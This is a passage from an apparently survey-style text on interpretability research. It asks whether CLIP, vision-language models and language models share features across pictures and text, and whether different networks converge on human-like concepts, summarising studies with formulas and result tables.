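Here $f_i(x)$ and $f_j(y)$ are the activations of feature $i$ on the picture and feature $j$ on the caption, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions. Two different features raise the score if the angle between their directions is less than 90 degrees. If both baseball features had an activation of 1, they would add 0.58, compared with 1 for a single shared feature. Papadimitriou and colleagues average each of these terms over matching pairs and call the result the Bridge Score. For example, it connects a picture feature for surfboards with a group of related caption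 features.

Both accounts can describe the same embeddings. Scaled to length 1, the caption direction for baseball equals 0.58 times the picture direction plus 0.81 times a perpendicular direction. Researchers can treat these as two related features, or as one joint feature plus a correction that only captions need. The embeddings don't determine which description is right, so they have to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity or how well each description supports interventions.

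### Autoencoders that favour joint features

Kaushik and colleagues use this kind of rewriting to prove that if every picture's embedding is similar enough to its caption's, a fully split dictionary can be turned into one in which every matching pair shares an active feature. But the proof adds a new direction for each pair, so a million pairs could require a million extra directions, and it doesn't show that a reasonably small joint dictionary exists.

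To look for one, they added a group-sparse term to the autoencoder's loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{f_i(x)^2+f_i(y)^2}$$

If a picture and its caption each activate one feature at a strength of 1, the penalty sums to about 1.41 when they share the feature and 2 when they use different ones, so training favours a shared feature. The method also hid the same random set of features from both members of a pair during training, so the autoencoder had to encode both with the same remaining features.

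On COCO, this raised the number of features active on both modalities from 5,364 to 6,909. To find out how much of CLIP's matching ability survived, Kaushik and colleagues classified pictures by comparing their active features with those of the category names. In this test they used autoencoders trained on a larger collection of captioned images. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Representation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
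| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard autoencoder | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| Group-sparse autoencoder with hidden features | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
| CLIP's own embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

The improvement is substantial, but on ImageNet the joint features still lose almost half of CLIP's accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues meant the test to measure alignment and don't recommend replacing CLIP's embeddings with the features.

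Joint features also make it easier to name what a classifier relies on. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blonde hair and named each feature after the word with the closest caption embedding. With the standard autoencoder, the features that contributed most to a "blonde" prediction included ones named "cactus" and "polar bear". With the group-sparse autoencoder, nearly all of the top features had names such as "blonde woman", which suggested that the classifier relied partly on gender.

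Lee and colleagues object that combining two directions has a cost. If the cosine between them is $\rho$, the best single replacement lies halfway between, and it misses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared length of each. For the baseball features that is 21%. They propose keeping the two autoencoders separate and pairing their features by correlation after training. This table gives their results for CLIP with 32 active features per input. The retrieval columns show how often the right caption or picture came first, in per cent:

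| Method | Reconstruction error | Finding the caption | Finding the picture | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| With Dhimoïla and colleagues' reward | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| With the group-sparse term | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Two autoencoders, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Pairing the features afterwards was much better for retrieval and didn't increase the reconstruction error. But with 64 active features, the group-sparse autoencoder found the right caption slightly more often (11.8% against 11.2%) and was much better on ImageNet (33.0% against 19.3%).

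Lee and colleagues also checked whether the feature that best detected an object in pictures was the same as, or paired with, the one that best detected it in captions. This was true for 29 of the 65 kinds of everyday object with their own method, 16 with one standard autoencoder and 5 with the group-sparse term. A method can therefore produce many features that are active on both images and text without giving each concept a single feature.

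### Training CLIP to have joint features

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, changed the model instead of the autoencoder. They trained a new version of CLIP on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, making the embeddings 72 times longer (55,296 numbers) and replacing every negative number with zero. They didn't need an autoencoder because under 1% of the numbers in an embedding were active and each number could serve as a feature.

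The ban on negative numbers probably explains why this produces joint features. Without negative numbers, a picture and a caption have a similarity above zero only if at least one feature is active on both. A fully split representation would give every pair a similarity of zero, making it useless for CLIP's training task, but nothing rules out such a representation in ordinary CLIP.

Most of the new model's features did have intermediate modality scores, and already did after 1% of training. Qin and colleagues also compared the words and pictures that activated each feature most, and found that they matched for most features. The feature for "dog" responded to photographs, logos and printed text. Other features were closer to topics, like many of the neurons from 2021. A "British" feature responded to pictures of money, buildings and food, but the words that activated it were mostly names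 of cities.

Qin and colleagues trained two sparse models, with 0.66% and 0.47% of the numbers active, and compared them with an ordinary CLIP model of the same basic design. All figures are in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Average of six fine-grained classification tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
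| Finding the right picture for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Classification was barely affected, but retrieval got worse, more so in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject of a picture, whereas COCO's captions often mention several things. The longer embeddings also gave the image network 14% more parameters, and the researchers couldn't say how much these contributed to the good performance.

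The accuracy is still far higher than what autoencoders have recovered from ordinary CLIP using joint features, so a model evidently doesn't need separate features for pictures and captions to do CLIP's job. Ordinary CLIP may still use separate features, since its training never required joint ones, and Qin and colleagues point out that their findings from the sparse models don't carry over directly to existing models.

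## Do language models use the same features for pictures as for words?

Unlike CLIP, vision-language models such as LLaVA process pictures and words with the same neurons. An image network turns each patch of a picture into a vector, a small projection converts it to the same length as a token's vector, and a language model processes the converted patches together with the text. A single feature can then respond to both pictures and words, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to do.

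The language model appears to receive pictures in a different form from words and to convert them, in its early and middle layers, into something closer to the features it uses for words. How close these are depends a lot on the model and the test. In the one model where researchers sorted thousands of features, few responded to the same concept in both pictures and words.

### A language model that had only read text

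Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that combined BEIT, an image network trained on pictures without captions, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer between them turned each of a picture's 196 patches into a vector of the length GPT-J uses for a token. Only this layer was trained on captioned pictures. GPT-J received the 196 vectors and the words "A picture of", then wrote the rest of the caption.

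The translation from pictures to words seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer. If the linear layer did the translating, it would turn a patch that shows a horse into something like the token "horse". To check, the researchers looked up the five tokens closest to each vector the layer produced. For a picture of a snowboarder, these included "Nelson", "Garden" and "vanilla". Over 1,000 pictures, the tokens fitted the picture no better than tokens close to random vectors did (19.17 against 19.22, on a score where nouns from human captions reached 27.89). The vectors must have contained information about the pictures, since GPT-J could caption them, but they didn't resemble the vectors for the matching words.

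To find the neurons involved, Schwettmann and colleagues scored each one by its contribution to the first noun of the caption:

$$g_k = z_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}$$

- $z_k$ is the value of neuron $k$ on an image patch.
- $y$ is the score that GPT-J gives the noun.
- The fraction is how fast $y$ changes when $z_k$ changes a little.

A neuron with a value of 3 and a slope of 0.01 gets 0.03, which is a rough estimate of how much the noun's score would fall if the neuron's value were set to zero. Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5–10 of 28. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the running total, so the researchers could also calculate which tokens it makes more likely. Neuron 2019 in layer 14 was active on the parts of pictures that show horses, and it made "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely.

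The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring neurons. Switching off 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of GPT-J's neurons, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The caption "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after 100 neurons were switched off and "a tiger" after 6,400. The caption "A man and his horse" became "the soldiers on the road". Switching off random neurons changed neither caption.

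Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had ranked the neurons by their effect on that noun. The new captions are more informative than the drop. GPT-J still described an animal when it no longer mentioned the dog, so these neurons seem to carry specific content and not just the general ability to write captions.

GPT-J learned from text alone which words these neurons promote, so captioning a picture relies on what the model learned from text. But Schwettmann and colleagues gave the model only pictures, so their experiments don't show whether the horse neuron is also active when GPT-J reads the word "horse". A multimodal neuron in the CLIP study's sense would have to respond to both the picture and the word. The linear layer was also trained to produce whatever input made GPT-J write the right caption, so it may activate these neurons in a way that text never does.

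### Comparing other inputs with English

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for shared representations across many more kinds of input. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from different senses. For each matching pair, such as a picture and its caption, they measured how similar the model's activations were at each layer, then subtracted the average similarity of pairs that didn't match.

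Matching pairs had more similar representations than other pairs, usually most clearly in the early or middle layers. This was true of English and Chinese translations, pictures and captions in two vision-language models (LLaVA and Chameleon), sound clips and their labels in the audio model SALMONN, and sums written in digits and in words. "5+3" was similar to "five plus three", which could come from matching each digit with its name, but it was also closer to "two plus six" than to sums with a different result.

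This is a fairly weak test, because a picture of a dog would be closer to its own caption than to a random one even if the picture and its caption shared only a vague topic such as animals.

Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last. Given "[1.0, 2.0," in a Python program, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the word "and", although the next item should be a number. On pictures of a single colour, the token closest to a patch in LLaVA was the right colour word a little over 20% of the time at best. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but most patches were closest to some other token. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the lens returned mostly Chinese in the middle layers even when the text was English. So the lean towards English in other models seems to depend on the main language of the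 training text.

To test whether the models use what the inputs share, the researchers steered them with English words while they processed something else:

| Input | English words used | Intended change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish or Chinese text | "Good" and "Bad" | More positive or negative text | About as effective as steering in the text's own language |
| "4=1+" | "three" and "two" | "2+1" instead of "3" | Over 90% of sums at best |
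| Python's "range(" | "start" and "end" | Two numbers in the brackets instead of one | Up to 67% of 159 cases |
| Picture of two colours | Name of a third colour | Model names the new colour and the untouched one | Over 80% of 48 cases at best |
| Animal sounds | Name of another animal | Different answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" | More likely as the strength increased |

The arithmetic result is the most convincing. The model wrote a smaller number than it otherwise would have, then added "+1" to keep the sum correct. Simply making the number 2 more likely wouldn't explain that correction.

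The colour experiment is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues replaced the activations for one of the two colours with a vector made from colour words, from some layer onward. Chameleon could evidently use a word's vector in place of a picture's, but that doesn't mean a red patch normally produces a vector like the one for "red". In a finer test, which compared single patches with the names of the objects they showed, Chameleon's patches matched better than chance in only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't significant. LLaVA's patches matched much better.

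### When words fail to steer pictures

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, ran a more demanding test on LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. They picked 50 random pairs of ImageNet categories. For each pair, they averaged the activations on pictures of one category, subtracted the average for the other, and added the difference to the activations at every patch of a new picture. This changed the model's descriptions predictably. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model kept the outdoor setting and described a picnic.

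They then made the vectors from the category names, using either the names' output vectors or the model's activations when it read them. Neither kind did better than a random vector. The direction that makes LLaVA-NeXT treat a picture as pizza is evidently not the direction for the word "pizza". CLIP's picture and caption directions for baseball also differed, but less.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Chameleon learned from pictures and text together from the start, whereas LLaVA-NeXT began as a text model and was later trained to handle pictures. Wu and colleagues replaced activations and used four colours, while Rajaram and colleagues added a vector and used a wide range of objects. Adding a vector is closer to what a shared feature should make possible, because it changes one thing and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

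Rajaram and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a mixture of picture and text activations. The features for the two were mostly separate, with more sharing in deeper layers. However, the model may rely little on the image patches in those layers. When the researchers set all the patches to zero at any layer after the 12th, the descriptions stayed coherent, and steering the patches also had less effect in later layers. A coherent description can still be wrong, but if the language model has moved most of the picture's content to the text tokens by layer 12, sharing on the patches in later layers matters little for its answer.

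### Do a text model's features keep their meaning?

If a model learns from text and then adapts to pictures, its old features might describe the pictures too. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested this in a post on the Alignment Forum, which they presented as work in progress. They took a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma 2B, a text model, and applied it unchanged to the image patches in a version of LLaVA built on that model. The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 categories, and the researchers used 100 pictures of each. The table gives the most common feature for four categories, by its description from text, with the number of pictures that activated it:

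| Pictures | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | Recipes and server deployment (30) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscraper | Property listings and office space (11) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Boy | Sports teams and community organisations (17) | Traditional clothing (87) | Clothing products (89) |
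| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layer 0, most of the descriptions are unrelated to the pictures, but by layers 10 and 12 most of them fit. This agrees with what Schwettmann and colleagues found in GPT-J.

Some matches may come from a shared word rather than a shared meaning. At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing was active on 89 of the 100 cloud pictures. Clouds in the sky and cloud computing have little in common except the word, so the model may have linked the picture to the word "cloud" and then to everything associated with that word. Or the feature may represent the word itself, in which case its description is too narrow. When Chen and colleagues used a dictionary from a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, the top feature for clouds was the word "cloud" in various contexts.

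The counts also measure only sensitivity, which is how often a feature is active on pictures of a given kind. The researchers discarded features that occurred more than 1,000 times across the 10,000 pictures, but they kept features just below that limit, so dolphins could be less than a tenth of the pictures that activated the underwater feature. Some common features also made no sense, such as one for ageing skin that was active on 59 pictures of clouds at layer 10.

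Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the features, and it sorted the pictures nearly as well as one trained on LLaVA's image network. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported promising first results with the same approach on another model and three collections of pictures. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that features keep their meaning between words and pictures, because a classifier learns what each feature indicates about a picture and could work just as well if the features had changed their meaning completely.

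Another approach is to train the dictionary further and measure how much it changes. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) took dictionaries from the text model Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE, which adapts that model to pictures. The features' directions hardly changed at any layer when this training used only text tokens, but when it used image patches, they changed a lot in the early layers and stayed close to the originals only in later ones. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports the same contrast in the early layers, using 50,000 pictures with questions. So learning to process pictures seems to leave the features for words largely intact, but the early-layer features describe the contents of image patches poorly.

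### Sorting features into visual, textual and multimodal

None of this shows how many features respond to one concept in both forms. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, developed a method for counting them and applied it to the first 5,000 of 131,072 dictionary features from layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT 8B:

1. They ran pictures with questions and answers through the model and recorded each feature's average activation, separately for the patches and the text.
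2. For each feature, they collected the five examples with the highest average on patches and the five with the highest average on text.
3. A larger model described what each set of five had in common, if anything.
4. They called a feature multimodal if it had two descriptions and both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, gave these a similarity above 0.8. If the two differed, the feature went to the side whose description fitted its examples better.

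| Class | Features | Share of all 5,000 | Share of labelled features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textual | 2,291 | 45.8% | 79.2% |
| Visual | 470 | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| Multimodal | 132 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| No label | 2,107 | 42.1% | – |

A multimodal feature for breakfast food was active on pictures of breakfasts and on words such as "eggs" and "bacon". A feature for black-and-white photography counted as textual, even though people can see whether a photograph is black and white.

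The number of multimodal features depends on the chosen threshold of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would give 223, and 0.9 would give only 23. Only 249 features had two descriptions, so at most 8.6% of the labelled features could count as multimodal at any threshold. With questions about a different collection of pictures, the method found 9 multimodal features among the first 1,000, compared with 19 with the original collection.

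The method could overcount or undercount shared features. The larger model was given the question and answer when it described the patches, and the picture when it described the text, which could make the two descriptions agree too easily. With only five examples per feature, the method could also miss features that respond to a concept in both forms but have something else in their top five. Layer 24 is also well past the point where LLaVA-NeXT 7B seemed to stop using its patches. If the 8B version behaves the same way, an earlier layer would be a better place to count.

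*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of features in LLaVA 1.5 when the model processed an ImageNet category as a picture and as text. It found some overlap for most of the categories it examined, which it describes as a preliminary, qualitative result. Features that are active on almost any input would also produce some overlap.

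### Faces made of text

A language model can also receive a picture as text. ASCII art is drawn with keyboard characters, such as two @ signs for eyes. In SVG, a format for web graphics, code lists the shapes and their positions. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active on the eyes of a face in both formats and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. They had removed all comments and labels from the drawings, so the model had to recognise the eyes from the characters or the code.

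The feature depended on the rest of the drawing. It was inactive on an @ by itself but activated when the lines above formed the top of a head. In SVG, it activated only if a circle for the face came earlier. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the feature stopped activating. A language model processes text in order, so it had not yet processed the rest of the face when it reached the eyes.

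Tarng and colleagues saw the same kind of dependence in a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, using an SVG drawing of a dog. A feature for mouths was most active on the curve for the dog's mouth. When they moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the feature became most active on the collar, a rounded red rectangle. In another dog, drawn by a person, the nose activated no nose feature until they moved its line of code below the eyes. These features combine shape with context, which is closer to how people recognise a mouth in a simple drawing than matching it against a list of shapes would be. But they can also misidentify or miss parts that a person looking at the finished picture would recognise.

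To test whether Sonnet 4.5 uses the same features when it draws, the researchers gave it the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a similar one. They steered the model with features they had found using ordinary sentences about subjects such as smiles and cats. Suppressing a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, and suppressing it less strongly produced a straight mouth. Steering with the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Steering with a feature for saying "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and steering with one for "wrinkles" added wrinkles.

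The smile result is good evidence for a shared feature because the word "smile" appears nowhere in the code. The mouth is a curve that starts and ends at height 60 and bends towards 80. SVG measures height from the top down, so the curve is a smile. To turn it into a frown, the model has to replace the 80 with a number less than 60. A feature that only made the word "smile" more or less likely would not be expected to change that number.

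Features that promote a word steered the drawings better than features that respond to the thing it names, so recognising a smile and drawing one may depend on partly different features. Tarng and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and didn't count how often such features fail. The model also received the drawings as tokens, so the results don't show that these features respond to photographs.

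### The same drawing as text and as a picture

Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, measured how well models recognise ASCII art in general. The test has 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 concepts, and the model chooses between four answers. Each drawing can go in as text, as a picture of that text, or as both. People got 98% right on a sample, and guessing would get 25%. The researchers later extended the test to models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

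| Model | As text | As a picture | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| CogVLM2 | 24.7 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 |

Claude Opus 4 did little better than guessing on the text version, although Anthropic found that both a weaker and a later Claude model had features for the eyes and mouths of ASCII faces. These findings are compatible because a feature can respond to both words and some drawings without responding to most drawings. Claude itself drew the faces in Anthropic's study, and a simple smiley is about the easiest ASCII drawing there is.

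Jia and colleagues suspect that models struggle with drawings made of text characters because of how they split text into tokens. Tokens group characters that are next to each other in a line, but a drawing also depends on which characters are above each other. This explanation fits their finding that models did better on small drawings when given them as text and on large ones when given them as pictures.

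Giving a model both the text and picture versions usually lowered accuracy compared with the picture alone, by 7 points for GPT-4o. The abstract states that no model benefited, but a few open models gained slightly, including all three versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The losses could be a sign that the model keeps text and pictures separate, or equally a sign of sharing between them, since a badly understood text version can interfere with the picture only if both affect the same answer somewhere in the model.

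Further experiments on the smallest Qwen2.5-VL suggest that its trouble with pictures of ASCII art comes from the image network. Shrinking the pictures until the characters blurred raised accuracy from 34.8% to 52.3%, so reading the characters seems to interfere with recognizing the shape, much as the label "iPod" interfered with CLIP's recognition of an apple. Training the image network on ASCII art raised accuracy to 75.5%, while training only the language model raised it to 36.0%. The language model could therefore already name most of these things when the image network gave it a usable description.

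## Do networks share concepts because the concepts are in the world?

GPT-J needed only one newly trained layer to caption pictures, although it had learned from text alone and its image network from pictures without captions. One layer may have been enough because both networks had already learned similar things about the same world. That idea leads to an argument for expecting networks to have human concepts:

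1. Networks trained on different data arrive at similar features.
2. The best explanation is that the features reflect structure in the world.
3. People learn from the same world.
4. The features should therefore be close to human concepts.

Recent evidence supports the claim that networks share broad categories, but gives much less support for the claim that they share fine detail. It is harder to establish that they share concepts because the concepts are in the world, since nearly all of these networks learned from text and photographs that people made, and many have similar designs.

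### Versions of the argument

The universality claim in *Zoom In* was an early version of the first step. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, covers the whole argument. Wentworth starts from the idea that only a small part of the information about a system matters far away from it. For example, you can predict the reading on a gas tank's pressure gauge from the gas's temperature and density, without knowing the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, such summaries are the concepts people typically use, and many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth thinks this would make it much easier to align AI systems with what people want. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of this research programme, separates the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical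 account of which abstractions are natural, and networks could share concepts even if that account is wrong.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) defend the first two steps in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to pictures and text. They expect convergence because fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

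### Comparing a vision model with a language model

A vision model and a language model have different neurons, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model treats as similar. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture they found the ten others with the most similar activations, did the same for its caption, and counted how many picture–caption pairs were on both lists:

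$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{k}$$

- $n$ is the number of pairs, 1,024 in this case.
- $A_i$ is the set of $k$ pairs whose pictures are nearest to picture $i$, with $k=10$.
- $B_i$ is the set of $k$ pairs whose captions are nearest to caption $i$.

If two of the ten pairs nearest to a picture of a lighthouse are also among the ten nearest to its caption, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, and so did better vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that could handle more tasks were more alike. But the highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

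They also proved that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some training methods teach a network to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ in such a network becomes

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often they occur together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are how often each occurs, and $c$ is a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions would occur together equally often, so both networks would learn the same similarities. Colours come fairly close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues found that the colours that appear together in photographs and the colour words that appear together in text give roughly the same layout, which also resembles human colour perception.

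For most other subjects the assumption is doubtful. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that captions leave things out, and how often people mention two things together in text can differ from how often those things occur together. Most sheep are white, for example, but a writer has more reason to mention a sheep's colour when it is black.

### Does the agreement survive better measurement?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large networks can look similar by chance. Some similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of neurons per layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

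To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and found the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction lowers a score of 0.30 to 0.07 if shuffled captions often reach 0.25. For CKA, a common measure that uses the similarities between all inputs and not just the nearest ones, it reduced the correlation with language model quality from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also discusses a measure of global structure that does rise with model size, so the convergence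 may not be purely local.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious objection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger set, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make. When they enlarged the set from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored 0.35–0.62 even in the larger sets.

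The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten items. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local is probably agreement about broad categories. On ImageNet, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences between pictures, but only 51–58% on a measure that ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity.

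Poor captions explain some of this gap. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption is a noisy description of a scene and that studies usually don't correct for the noise. But Koepke and colleagues found that making captions longer stopped helping after 100–250 words, and a large gap remained.

They also tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones didn't continue the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to the captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's exam score and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clear descriptions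 seem to matter more than long ones. The best agreement scores between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their results don't show agreement on fine detail.

### One dictionary for four language models

Two networks can have the same neighbours without having the same features. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, looked at features more directly by training one dictionary for four small language models from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each of its 32,768 features has a separate direction in each model but should be active on the same text in all of them. The table counts a feature as used by a model if it was among the 128 most active on at least 0.1% of tokens:

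| Models that use the feature | Features |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
| One | 1,144 |
| None, because it is too rare | 19,190 |

Of the 13,570 features that at least one model used this often, 79% were common to all four. On an average token, the four models shared 59 of their 128 most active features, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The rare features matter too, because a feature for something as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge would almost certainly be rare. The rare features' activations in different models had a median correlation of 0.82, so many of them also seem to be shared.

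These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because the training rewards features that can reconstruct one model's activations from another's. In a smaller experiment without this reward, the correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70. When Ognev and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each model and matched the features afterwards, the median correlation was only about 0.45. But two dictionaries trained on the same model reached only 0.77, so differences between the models don't fully explain the low correlation.

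They also froze the shared dictionary and fitted Hunyuan 1.8B, a new model from an unrelated developer, to it. The dictionary reconstructed this model's activations about as well as one made specifically for it. This is good evidence that one dictionary can describe many language models, though they trained a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan.

A shared feature doesn't necessarily have the same function in every model. Scores for each feature's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. Shared features can also be hard to name. An automatic method found a clear description for only about 11% of them, much the same rate as for separate dictionaries. Limitations of the method may partly explain the low rate, but a feature can evidently be common to four models without having an obvious human label.

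### Did people put the categories in the data?

*SharedSAE* compared four models on English web pages, and all four had learned from text that people wrote. People gave dogs their own word, and they choose which animals to write about and what to put in the centre of a photograph. Models could therefore share human categories because the data already contain them.

If this explanation is right, today's models would still have features close to human concepts, but there would be no reason to expect the same of a system that learned mainly from sensor readings or its own experiments.

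Researchers can't easily rule out that networks share concepts because they share training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data are unattainable for models of this size, and treats separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern that favours the shared-data explanation. Words on related topics formed clear groups in three of four language models, but synonyms did so in only one. Words on the same topic tend to appear in the same texts, so the models seem to have learned which words appear together more reliably than which words mean the same thing.

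### Are the networks alike because of their design?

The same study found that a language model's family of designs predicted its similarity to other models better than its developer or data source did. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, reported that untrained language models, whose weights were random, were more alike (CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

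If that were right, most of the similarity would come from the design, and training would reduce it. But Usama and Chang used CKA on only 800 problems, and Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated when a layer has many neurons and the test has few examples. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* and a large study of vision models described below both found that untrained networks score close to zero on other measures. Design alone therefore can't explain the agreement, though it may influence what networks learn.

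Another of Usama and Chang's results is harder to dismiss. Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), and a nearest-neighbour measure gave the same pattern. If models became alike by representing the world correctly, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right, but Usama and Chang found this only for mathematics.

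In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that shared features tend to match human concepts. They gave 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 vision models and summarised each model's similarities between pictures with 50 dimensions. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, and asked people what its 64 highest-scoring pictures had in common. People found no pattern in 78% of the most model-specific dimensions, but in only 4% of the most widely shared ones. About 80% of the most widely shared dimensions grouped pictures by meaning, sometimes together with appearance. Differences in design, training task, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions the models shared.

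This result has two limitations. The pictures came from a collection that people had organised into 1,854 kinds of object, so human categories were the most obvious structure to find. The dimensions specific to one model also accounted for as much of its similarity structure as the shared ones did, so a vision model may have many human-like features and still depend heavily on others that nobody can name.

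### Networks that learn without human language

Networks trained without text or captions offer a better test, because the explanations make different predictions about them:

| Source of the similarity | Networks with different designs | Networks trained on data without human categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world | Similar | Similar to networks trained on human data |
| Human categories in the data | Similar if both learn from human data | Not similar to networks trained on human data |
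| Design | Less similar | Similar only if the designs are |

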